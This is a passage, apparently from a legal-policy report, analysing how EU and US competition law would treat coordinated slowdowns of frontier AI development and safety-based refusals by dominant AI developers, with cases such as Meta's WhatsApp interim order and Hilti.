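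Within a day Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a third leading developer, wrote that "Dario is right". On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also called for pacing in her State of the Union address. She promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Her support matters because the Commission enforces Article 101, but her speech does not exempt anyone from it.

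### What the developers have agreed since

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) objects that the accord lets the companies define their own oversight. The accord raises little concern under competition law, because a promise to hire auditors does not limit what any company develops.

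In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. It also outlined a law requiring risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and would pace frontier AI development more generally. Amodei still considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable".

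By early December Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the strongest competitors in the industry, were sharing data on how fast their models were improving. They disagreed about how to measure that speed and when to slow down, according to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026). The risk under EU law depends on the details of the exchange. Sharing published figures about models already on sale would be a minor concern, but sharing private figures about unreleased models would come close to the exchanges that the Commission treats as restrictions by object.

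### The American dispute

American law is at least as hostile to a slowdown agreement as EU law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that US courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models closely resembles such an agreement. Even if a court considered the reasons, it might not accept safety as a justification. When an association of engineers banned competitive bidding, it argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 as an attack on the basic policy of the antitrust laws.

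Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since most of the potential victims are not parties to any transaction. But a developer's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal enforcement policy.

The first such case arrived within a week of Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the consumers accuse the companies of coordinating a slowdown that would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and of doing so mostly on 12 September. Their evidence consists of public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).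 Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need a waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The consumers have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Altman promised to match access for evaluators, which does not by itself slow anyone down. His remark about the waiver is more damaging if he meant that OpenAI would start coordinating on speed.

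US federal authorities can promise not to prosecute developers, but they cannot stop consumers or states from suing. A White House waiver would therefore protect developers much less than an act of Congress, which is one argument for a legislated exemption even if the lawsuits would be weak.

Opponents of an exemption come from both left and right. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes its own way to structure safety talks. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), on the conservative site The Patriot Post, accuses the companies of wanting to "form a cartel". Noah, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), criticises Trump for thinking that no regulation is necessary, but also does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

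The administration has shown little interest in a slowdown. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing of the accord, the vice president praised its approach of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the government's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An exemption would also weaken competition between model developers, and Ferguson, the FTC chair, thinks competition works best in that part of the industry.

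Felstead opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened a joint inquiry into their rules on cooperation between competitors, and several commenters have asked the agencies to protect work on AI safety. New guidelines could at least set out for courts and companies when a pause deserves a full analysis instead of automatic condemnation.

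### The car emissions decision

Article 101(1)(b) expressly mentions agreements that limit technical development. On 8 July 2021, the European Commission issued its first cartel decision based solely on such limits. The case was about diesel cars and concerned Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen, including Volkswagen's subsidiaries Audi and Porsche.

The companies' cars cleaned their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a urea solution that breaks down nitrogen oxides. A car that uses more AdBlue can clean its exhaust more thoroughly, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Between 2009 and 2014 the carmakers agreed on tank sizes and the distance a car should travel between refills, and they exchanged sensitive information about AdBlue consumption. This assured each carmaker that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required.

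The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because the case was novel, a discount that AI developers could no longer expect. Developers that secretly agreed to slow down would also risk being reported, since any one of them could escape a fine by revealing the agreement.

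The Commission also told the carmakers which forms of cooperation had been lawful. They could standardise the AdBlue filler opening, discuss quality standards for AdBlue, and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it. The equivalents for AI would be a common format for test results, standards for what makes a good test, and shared software for running it. None of these determines how good a product may become or when a company may sell it.

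A slowdown agreement would resemble the carmakers' agreement in form, since in both cases competitors hold back technology they could have offered, but the aims are very different. The carmakers harmed the public by agreeing not to compete on making cars cleaner. AI developers would be agreeing not to compete on making models more capable, in the hope of making them safer, and could argue that this prevents public harm.

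That difference probably would not stop a slowdown agreement from being classed as a restriction by object. Ireland's main beef processors once planned to cut their capacity by about a quarter, with the companies that stayed paying the others to leave. They argued that the industry had too many plants and needed to become more efficient. In *Beef Industry Development Society* (2008), the Court of Justice held that an agreement can have a restrictive object even if it also has a legitimate aim, and that any benefits should be considered under the exemption in Article 101(3). AI developers could argue that the dangers of AI make their agreement different, but if they agreed to a fixed limit on training, there would be little doubt about what they were restricting.

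### Developers that slow down on their own

A developer that decides on its own to delay a model stays outside Article 101, even if it is reacting to its rivals. EU competition law lets companies adapt intelligently to what they see competitors doing. If Google noticed that OpenAI had postponed a release and decided that it too could spend another month testing, there would be no agreement.

Several developers might slow down at about the same time for the same reason. Amodei wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If five boards separately reached that conclusion, the delays would look coordinated from outside. The Court of Justice ruled in *Wood Pulp* (1993) that parallel conduct proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation, and a frightening accident would be a plausible explanation for the delays.

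A developer can slow down on its own without legal risk, but this rarely achieves much. Anthropic has warned, in a passage Felstead quotes, that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation the company wants. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking developers to pause large training runs for six months, but no developer did.

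### Announcements that invite rivals to follow

A developer that pauses alone achieves little, so it has reason to tell its rivals that it would slow down if they did. Saying so in public carries less legal risk than saying it in a private meeting, because customers and authorities hear it too. But public announcements can still be unlawful. The Commission warns in its guidelines that competitors can reach a common understanding through a series of public statements in which they respond to one another.

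The container shipping investigation suggests when public announcements can become unlawful coordination between rivals. Fourteen shipping companies had been announcing price increases several weeks in advance. They gave the size of the increase but not the full new price, and they were not bound to charge it. Customers could do little with this information, but the companies could use it to test whether their rivals would follow. To settle the case without a finding of guilt, the companies promised to publish fuller prices, to treat them as binding maximums, and to announce them no more than 31 days before they took effect.

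A developer could apply the same idea to a slowdown by announcing that it will not release its next model until the model passes a particular published test. Customers learn something useful about the product, and the developer is bound whether or not anyone follows. It would be much riskier for the developer to announce that it will delay the model until March only if two named rivals do the same. Customers cannot rely on an announcement that depends on the rivals' answers, and it is aimed mainly at those rivals.

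Anthropic's statement in June, also quoted by Felstead, lies somewhere between these examples. Anthropic said it expected that "we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. That is a conditional offer to competitors, but without a date, model or limit. A rival could not accept it without working out nearly all the terms, so it is closer to a political appeal than to a bargain.

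The statements of 12 September would be a weak basis for a case under Article 101 if nothing had followed them. Altman endorsed pacing in general, and his only specific promise was to admit evaluators. The more the companies discuss measurements and thresholds with each other, the easier it is to read those early statements as the start of an agreement. Talking to governments is much safer. Developers may jointly ask for a legal limit on speed, provided they do not use the campaign to agree on a limit among themselves.

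### A binding agreement

The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have made the most detailed proposal for a coordinated pause. As Felstead summarises it, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, which would pause work on similar models. They would then investigate the danger and resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor rather than with its rivals.

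Felstead considers the version with the auditor easier to defend in the United States but still risky, because one company's failed test stops another company's work. The same would be true in the EU. If every developer signs knowing that the others are signing too, the separate contracts amount to a common plan. Felstead also notes that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, prove that an agreement exists.

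If the five leading developers adopted this plan and limited each pause to six months, an authority would probably call it a restriction by object. The *Wouters* case law could not then justify the plan, so the developers would have to prove that it meets all four conditions for an exemption.

**Real gains.** The developers would have to show how they would use the extra time, for instance by moving computing power and staff from training to safety research, and why this would make models safer, since extra time is not a gain in itself. Amodei argues that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, and that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". That is a reason to expect gains, but an authority would want evidence, such as an earlier fault that developers fixed only because they had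 delayed a model. Outside evaluators could supply some of this evidence.

**Indispensability.** The failure of the 2023 letter suggests that a purely voluntary pause would not work, which helps the developers' case, but they would still have to justify each restriction. If the danger is that customers will misuse a model, delaying its release may be enough, and a ban on training it goes too far. A limit on training is easier to defend when the danger arises inside the developer's own systems, as with agents that escape during a test. The agreement would also have to go beyond what the AI Act already requires of each developer.

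**A fair share for consumers.** Delay costs customers something, because they have to wait for better models. Let *C* be that cost, *D* the damage that a disaster would do in Europe, and *k* the share of the damage that customers would bear. If the agreement reduces the probability of a disaster by *r*, customers come out ahead only if

*r* > *C*/(*kD*).

Suppose that a six-month pause would cost European customers €12 billion, that a disaster would cost €1 trillion, and that customers would bear 30% of that cost. For customers to benefit overall, the pause must reduce the probability of disaster by more than 12/(0.3 × 1,000) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. If the law counted everyone's benefits, the threshold would fall to 1.2 points. If it counted only customers' benefits but the disaster would cost €10 trillion, the threshold would be 0.4 points. The result depends almost entirely on numbers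 that nobody can measure, such as the cost of a disaster and how much a pause would reduce its probability.

The developers' own forecasts imply a larger *C*. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, some patients could die waiting for a cure after even a short delay, and an authority would have to count those deaths against the agreement. He would reply that a disaster would delay the cures for much longer.

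**No elimination of competition.** An agreement between all the leading developers would suspend competition on capability, which is probably the most important kind in this industry. But the developers could still compete on price, speed, reliability and the products they build around existing models. The Commission's guidelines also accept that companies may eliminate competition for a limited time if this has no effect on competition afterwards. A six-month agreement might pass that test, but one without an end date almost certainly would not.

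For a short pause, the third condition is therefore the hardest to meet. A good safety result could prove that the gains are real, but the developers must also show that the gains are large enough to compensate one particular group. Their case would be strongest if, after a serious incident, an independent body had identified a specific danger that a few months of work could plausibly fix. An agreement based only on a general wish to slow progress would almost certainly fail.

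### When the law requires a slowdown

None of these conditions matters if the state imposes the slowdown. In *Ladbroke Racing* (1997), the Court of Justice explained that Articles 101 and 102 apply only to conduct that companies adopt on their own initiative. If an EU regulation prohibited training above a certain level until an official evaluator gave permission, every developer could obey it without breaching competition law.

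Government encouragement does not make an agreement between rivals lawful. In 2001, during a crisis over mad cow disease, French farmers' and slaughterhouse federations agreed on minimum prices for cattle and a temporary stop to beef imports. Although the agriculture minister had urged them to agree, the Commission fined them €16.7 million. The EU courts later reduced the fines but upheld the finding of a cartel. Developers that agreed to limit the pace of AI development because von der Leyen had called for pacing would be in much the same position, as would the signatories of a voluntary accord in Washington.

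A member state also cannot give legal force to whatever the companies want. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled against Italian legislation under which a body composed mainly of industry representatives set minimum costs for road haulage. The body did not have to follow precise public-interest criteria, and the state did not have the final say. A law that let a committee of frontier developers decide how fast AI development may proceed would have the same weakness. Public officials would need to set the limit themselves, or at least set clear criteria and keep real control over the decision.

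An American antitrust waiver that allowed Anthropic and OpenAI to coordinate would not protect them from EU competition law. In 1988, wood pulp producers relied on a US statute that exempted export cartels from American antitrust law. The Court of Justice pointed out that the statute permitted such cartels but did not require them, so the producers could obey both legal systems. If Congress required Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, they would have a better defence, though the EU courts have not clearly settled whether compulsion by a foreign state is enough.

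Felstead calls legislation by Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The EU is a little closer to having such a law, since the Commission can already restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model under the AI Act. But the Commission uses that power on one model at a time, and a general limit on the speed of AI progress would probably need new legislation.

### Whether a slowdown would protect incumbents

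The companies asking for a slowdown are mostly the ones in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

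Leading developers could gain from a slowdown in several ways. If five developers each spend €20 billion a year on training new models and agree to halve that spending, together they save €50 billion a year without raising prices. They also keep their customers as long as nobody can offer anything much better. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, compares safety rules to an approval process that established drug companies design so that makers of cheap generic drugs can't afford it. It objects especially to restrictions on open models, which are one of the main ways challengers compete.

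Amodei replied, in an August post on X that The Code reproduced, that pacing should slow only the very best models, not companies that are catching up. He notes that California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below $500 million. Under his proposal, if a challenger is six months behind and the leader moves at half speed for a year, the leader would make six months' progress while the challenger made twelve, closing the gap.

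This answers the charge of protecting incumbents well, but it creates a safety problem. In the race model of Armstrong and his colleagues, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. Anthropic itself has warned that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, made a similar objection to Amodei, saying that an AI regulator would handicap the United States because China would not accept the same constraints, according to Fortune (2026). An agreement that also slowed the challengers would address this danger, but it would look far more like a cartel.

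Outside evaluators could make such an agreement easier to trust by checking whether members keep their promises, but they cannot easily tell whether the promises were necessary, and their independence depends partly on who pays them. Publishing the conditions for a pause in advance would help show whether it is necessary. If members may pause only when a model fails a named test, they cannot justify a pause by announcing a new danger just as a challenger is about to overtake them. Challengers should have a say in choosing the test, because the leaders could otherwise pick one that their own models pass easily.

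A time limit matters because competitors tend to grow comfortable with temporary arrangements. The pause should end automatically unless its members prove, with new evidence, that another is justified. Any developer should be able to join on the same terms and see the same safety findings. Developers should also be free to stay out without losing access to chips or cloud services, although each one that stays out makes the slowdown less effective.

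A public mandate answers the objection best, because an official who does not profit from the delay decides when it begins and ends. Officials could still be captured, since they may rely on the leading developers for most of what they know about the models. But they are accountable to voters and courts in ways that a committee of competitors is not. Companies that obey a legal limit also do not need an exemption from Article 101.

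## What the ban on abuse of dominance can change

Article 101 does not cover a developer that acts alone, but a dominant developer must still comply with Article 102. An authority can use Article 102 to make such a developer reopen a product it has closed to rivals, and the developer may reply that it closed the product to keep people safe.

### How an authority builds a case

Suppose the Commission suspects the leading seller of frontier models of driving out its rivals. To decide whether open-weight models belong to the same market, it can apply the price-rise test to an imaginary company that sells every frontier model. Let *t* be the rise as a fraction of the price, and *m* the share of the price that remains after the cost of running the model. The company earns *m* on each sale before the rise and *m* + *t* afterwards, so the rise is profitable as long as the company loses less than

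*t*/(*t* + *m*)

of its sales. If running costs take €4 of every €10 that customers pay, *m* is 0.6, and a 5% rise is profitable up to a loss of 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%. If a survey suggests that 12% of sales would go to open-weight models instead, those models belong in the market, and the leader's share of it is smaller. Models cost a great deal to train but much less to run, so margins can be high, and a fairly small amount of switching is then enough to widen the market.

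If the seller is dominant in the market defined this way, the authority has to show that its conduct was abusive. The seller can then argue that the conduct was objectively necessary, for instance for technical reasons, or that it produced gains that make up for the harm. In *Post Danmark* (2012), the Court of Justice held that these gains must result from the conduct and outweigh the harm to consumers, that there must be no less harmful way to achieve them, and that the conduct must leave effective competition in place. The seller has to supply the evidence for either defence.

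### Refusal, tying, self-preferencing and unfair terms

Even a dominant company can usually choose its customers. In *Bronner* (1998), the Court of Justice held that an Austrian newspaper publisher did not have to deliver a small rival's paper through its home-delivery network unless strict conditions were met. One of these, according to Dirkzwager's *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability*, is that access must be indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute.

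AI developers already refuse one another access to their models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its Claude models that it had given Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Even if Anthropic had been dominant, Windsurf would have struggled to show that Claude was indispensable, because it could also offer models from Google and OpenAI.

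Tying means making customers who want one product take another as well. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, began investigating Meta in July 2025 for building its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp without users asking for it. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, the authority was concerned that Meta was channelling its existing customers into a new market instead of winning them on merit. Meta could answer that an assistant is a feature of a modern messaging app, like a search bar. An authority therefore has to show that people see the two as separate products, and the millions who chose to use ChatGPT inside WhatsApp are good evidence that they do.

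A company engages in self-preferencing when it treats its own products better than those of rivals that depend on it. In *Google Shopping* (2024), the Court of Justice upheld a €2.4 billion fine against Google for promoting its own price-comparison service in search results while demoting others. Bologa reports that Gail Slater, a former head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, worries about a dominant cloud provider giving its own AI products better prices or earlier access to computing power. Self-preferencing is not always abusive under EU law. In *Google Shopping*, it mattered that Google's search engine was open to everyone in principle and that rivals could not easily replace the visitors it sent them.

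Unfair terms exploit customers directly. A dominant developer might refuse to serve a law firm unless the firm let it train future models on confidential documents. The developer would have to explain why it needed the documents to provide the service. Wanting to improve its models would probably not be enough if it could serve the firm equally well without them.

### How Meta closed WhatsApp

Until October 2025, Meta's terms for WhatsApp's business interface placed no limits on general-purpose assistants. The new terms still allowed businesses to offer automated customer support, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta faces probe over WhatsApp AI policy* explains, but companies whose product was the assistant itself had to leave WhatsApp by 15 January 2026. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* that, by OpenAI's count, 50 million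 people had been using ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

The Italian authority responded first, extending its investigation to the new terms in November 2025. AGCM (2025) warned that consumers' reluctance to change their habits could make the damage irreversible, and on 24 December the AGCM ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy. The European Commission had opened its own case on 4 December, after complaints from the developer of Poke, the French startup Agentik and a Spanish company, according to GDN Online. On 9 February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it might impose interim measures, which are temporary orders made before an investigation ends.

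Ribera said the fee that Meta introduced in March was "not economically sustainable for competitors". On 15 April the Commission announced that it intended to order free access, and extended its investigation to Italy so that it covered the whole European Economic Area. Meta then offered free access for one month, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. This did little to help a startup decide whether to build a product on WhatsApp, since Meta could start charging again before the product had found users.

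### The order of 9 June 2026

Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission impose interim measures if a company appears at first sight to have broken the competition rules and competition urgently risks serious and irreparable harm. Kirkwood adds that the measures must be proportionate. The Commission had used the power only once before, in 2019, against the chip maker Broadcom. A Commission-funded review of enforcement found that officials and lawyers considered the harm test too hard to meet.

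The Commission argued that small companies could still challenge large ones in the market for AI assistants, and that it might not be able to undo Meta's advantage later. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains that assistants with early access to WhatsApp gain users and data, which can give them a lasting lead. The Commission had established in the Broadcom case that interim measures can also prevent harm that builds up gradually, so it did not have to wait for a sudden collapse.

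Meta had five working days to restore free access on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. The order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. Ribera said the order requires no new engineering, since Meta only has to return to its earlier practice. That makes it much easier to justify as proportionate than an order to build something.

The final decision will need stronger proof, and lawyers disagree about what the Commission will have to prove. Steptoe expects the case to depend largely on whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants or merely attractive. But under *Android Auto*, a 2025 judgment about Google's software for cars, refusing access can be abusive even if access is not indispensable, as long as the dominant company built its platform for others to use, as Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android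 Auto* (2025) explains. The European Commission seems to rely on this rule, since it describes the interface as "developed for and previously open to third parties". Meta can object that it designed the interface for customer service and that assistants found a way to use it, but having let them in for so long weakens that objection.

### Meta's arguments and its appeal

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* lists three arguments by Meta that the Commission rejected: that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

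The first argument has some force for ChatGPT. Meta points out that people can reach assistants through app stores, websites, devices and partnerships, according to LexisNexis. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users worldwide in October 2025, so its 50 million WhatsApp users were probably a small minority. WhatsApp, which most Europeans already have on their phones, matters much more to a little-known startup.

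If assistants sent too many messages for Meta's systems, Meta could have taken the milder step of limiting how many messages any business could send. Instead, it excluded one kind of business, which competed with Meta AI.

Meta's best argument is against free access. In a statement quoted by ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), it complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use a paid product for nothing, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. *Android Auto* allows a dominant company to ask for appropriate payment. The Commission can defend free access as a temporary return to the old terms, but will find it harder to require it permanently.

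Meta challenged the order before the General Court in August 2026, as its lawyers at Slaughter and May confirm. *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026) describes the case as a test of the Commission's rarely used power. An appeal does not by itself suspend an order, so Meta has to comply unless the court grants a suspension. The court granted one in 2001, when the data company IMS Health challenged interim measures, because it had serious doubts about the Commission's legal reasoning and thought the harm was not irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew the measures.

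### What the order does for safety

The Commission did not examine whether any of the assistants were safe, and the order does not require them to pass a safety test to get access. The AI Act sets duties for the developers of the underlying models but does not require official approval of an ordinary chatbot before release. A small company could take an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and offer it inside the app where people talk to their families. Lonely or very young users might trust it more there than on an unfamiliar website.

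The added danger is mostly of this everyday kind. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can already use the same model through a website, and Meta itself argues that assistants are easy to find elsewhere. The order therefore probably has little effect on the risk of a catastrophe, except through any effect it has on the race between developers.

Keeping the rivals out would not have guaranteed safety either. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. If Meta AI is the only assistant on WhatsApp, a parent worried by such a report can't switch to another without leaving the app.

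Meta could reduce the risk by checking all assistants, including its own, against the same published rules. The order makes this awkward because it restores the October 2025 terms. Meta can presumably still enforce the general rules in those terms, such as those against fraud, but a new safety test might look like another way to exclude rivals. The Commission was more flexible in July 2026, when it decided under the DMA how Google must open Android to rival assistants. It let Google require certification for five sensitive features, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*. A similar arrangement for WhatsApp would be sensible if someone other than Meta made the final decision on who passes.

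### The inquiries into Google and Nvidia

On 9 December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into how Google uses other people's content for AI. Google Search answers many questions with AI-written summaries that draw on articles by news publishers and other websites. The Commission is concerned that Google does not pay publishers appropriately for this use, and that they cannot refuse it without losing visitors from Google Search. It is also examining YouTube, where creators have to let Google train its models on their videos, while YouTube's rules forbid rival developers from doing the same.

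The publishers' complaint is mainly about unfair terms, while the complaint about YouTube is also about excluding rivals. The two could lead to remedies that affect AI development in opposite directions. A right to refuse would reduce the material available to Google, whereas opening YouTube to other developers would give them more. Neither complaint has much to do with catastrophic risk. The publishers' case matters more for whether AI is beneficial, because AI summaries depend on people being paid to find out the facts. Kirkwood reports that such investigations last almost four years on average. At that pace, a decision would come in late 2029.

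Nvidia has attracted competition authorities' interest because developers depend on its chips and on CUDA. In December 2024 Reuters reported that the Commission was asking Nvidia's customers and rivals whether it bundled its products, which could amount to tying. This was early information gathering, not a formal case. In December 2026 Bologa described European scrutiny of Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, but that falls under merger control rather than the ban on abuse of dominance. France's competition authority has gone further with its own investigation, and had already expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA in a 2024 opinion on generative AI.

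Weakening Nvidia's position could harm safety. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can monitor AI development through its chips, partly because so few companies make them. If developers could easily switch between many suppliers, officials would have to supervise more companies and close more gaps in oversight. The difference may be small, since Nvidia and several of its rivals use the same manufacturer, TSMC, where governments could still apply controls.

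### When a dominant company says it excluded rivals for safety

Hilti, a toolmaker from Liechtenstein, sold nail guns that drive nails into concrete with small explosive cartridges. Other companies made cheaper nails that fitted the guns. Hilti tried to keep them out in several ways, including refusing to supply some customers with cartridges unless they also bought Hilti's nails. The European Commission found in 1987 that this was an abuse of dominance and fined Hilti 6 million ecu, a forerunner of the euro.

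Hilti replied that its rivals' nails were unreliable and could injure builders. In *Hilti AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, rejected this defence. The rivals sold their nails in Britain, where the law already penalised the sale of dangerous products and authorities could enforce it. Hilti had never asked those authorities to ban the nails. The court held that it is not a dominant company's job to remove products from the market on its own initiative because it considers them dangerous, whether or not it is right. Hilti appealed to the Court of Justice and lost in 1994.

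The judgment reflects a suspicion that a dominant company is badly placed to assess the safety of its rivals' products, because it profits when those rivals disappear. In 2024 the Commission fined the drug maker Teva €462.6 million, partly for spreading misleading claims about the safety of a rival's multiple sclerosis medicine. A dominant AI developer would run a similar risk if it told hospitals, without good evidence, that a competitor's model was dangerous, but it could still publish accurate test results.

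The *Android Auto* ruling gives dominant companies more room to protect their own products. In 2018 the energy company Enel X asked Google to make JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations, work on car screens through Android Auto. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025). The reasons Google gave included security concerns and the lack of a template, or basic software design, for that kind of app.

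The Court of Justice ruled that an authority needs tangible evidence that such a refusal could exclude competitors, but need not prove that it did, according to Skadden's *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025). The lack of a template justifies a refusal only if granting access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is impossible for other technical reasons. Otherwise the company must develop one within a reasonable time, for appropriate payment.

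### Applying the two cases to a dangerous model

A dominant developer that withholds its own dangerous model is in a better position than Hilti was, because the product it refuses to supply is the dangerous one and the AI Act requires it to reduce systemic risks from its models. Its position would be much closer to Hilti's if it asked others to stop dealing with a rival's model.

| What the dominant developer does | Likely result under Article 102 |
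|---|---|
| Releases a dangerous model to nobody | Lawful, because a company can generally decide not to launch a product |
| Lets only its own security business use the model | Risky, if rival security companies could use it equally safely |
| Cuts off a customer whose account is producing malware | Justified, if it treats other customers in the same way |
| Cuts off a competitor because of vague concerns about misuse | Probably abusive, if it harms competition |
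| Asks cloud companies to stop hosting a rival's model that it considers dangerous | Probably abusive; it should report the model to the AI Office |

The security business is the hardest case. Suppose the model is extremely good at finding flaws in software, and the developer uses it to sell a service that checks banks' systems. Other security companies want the same model. The developer has a real reason to limit the number of users, since each one could leak the model's findings or use them for an attack. But the developer also stands to make a large profit if the limit leaves it as the only seller.

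A dominant company that refuses access to its AI model on safety grounds could make its defence more credible by writing down its criteria before it knows who will apply, and by applying them to its own security team. It should also consider milder measures, such as checking customers' identities, blocking the most dangerous functions or letting approved companies use the model only on secure computers. If these would reduce the risk enough, a complete refusal would be hard to justify.

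It is also not entirely clear which dangers count. *Android Auto* concerned the security of the platform, but a model that helps someone design a pathogen may leave the developer's own systems secure. In that case, the developer would have to rely on the wider defence of objective necessity. In its 2009 guidance on Article 102, the Commission accepted that health and safety could support that defence, but repeated the point from *Hilti* that setting safety standards is normally a task for public authorities.

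That point assumes that an authority can act in time. In Hilti's case, builders could wait for an official to test the nails, but an AI agent attacking other companies' computers can do a lot of damage in an afternoon. A developer that cuts off a customer in such an emergency and tells the AI Office at once should have a good defence, even if no authority has yet decided that the customer is dangerous. The defence becomes weaker the longer the exclusion lasts without an official decision.

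A careful developer might still hesitate to refuse access to a dangerous model if its lawyers cannot tell it where the legal limits are. It could give the model to more companies than it wants to, just to avoid a dispute with a rival. The Commission could reduce this risk by publishing guidance on when developers may refuse access for safety reasons.

### Whether careless development could be an abuse

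The list of abuses in Article 102 is not exhaustive, so one could argue that a dominant developer abuses its position by rushing out a poorly tested model. Spending less on safety than its rivals saves the developer time and money, which helps it take their customers.

One difficulty with this argument is the usual test for low prices. Suppose it costs the dominant developer €9 to run its model for a given amount of use, and filters against dangerous requests would cost another €1. It leaves them out and charges €9.50. A careful rival with the same technology has costs of €10, so it loses €0.50 on every sale if it matches that price. But under *AKZO* (1991), an authority compares the price with the dominant company's own costs, and the developer's price is above its running costs because it left out the filters. A price below its total costs, including training, would still be abusive if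 it were part of a plan to eliminate a competitor, but the authority would have to prove the plan.

If the AI Act required the filters, the authority could cite the breach, as the Bundeskartellamt did with privacy law. It would still need to show that the money saved by omitting them could help the dominant company exclude rivals. Many careless releases would instead help rivals, because customers leave after an embarrassing failure.

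The argument also fits poorly with the usual explanation for careless development, which is that developers cut corners because their rivals are close behind. A developer under that much pressure may well not be dominant, while one that can ignore its rivals is more likely to be dominant but has less reason to hurry. A company can be both dominant and under pressure when it dominates an older market, such as search, and is racing to catch up in AI. Even then, the authority would have to connect the company's carelessness in AI to its power in the older market.

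The Commission could more easily act against a dominant AI developer for deceiving regulators about safety than for being careless about it. In *AstraZeneca* (2012), the Court of Justice upheld a finding that a dominant drug maker had abused its position by giving patent offices misleading information, which gave it longer protection against cheaper medicines. If a dominant developer hid a failed safety test from the AI Office to keep its model on sale while a more careful rival was still testing, the Commission could rely on that judgment. It would have to decide only whether the developer had misled the AI Office in a way that could keep the rival out, not how much testing was enough.

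## What merger control can change

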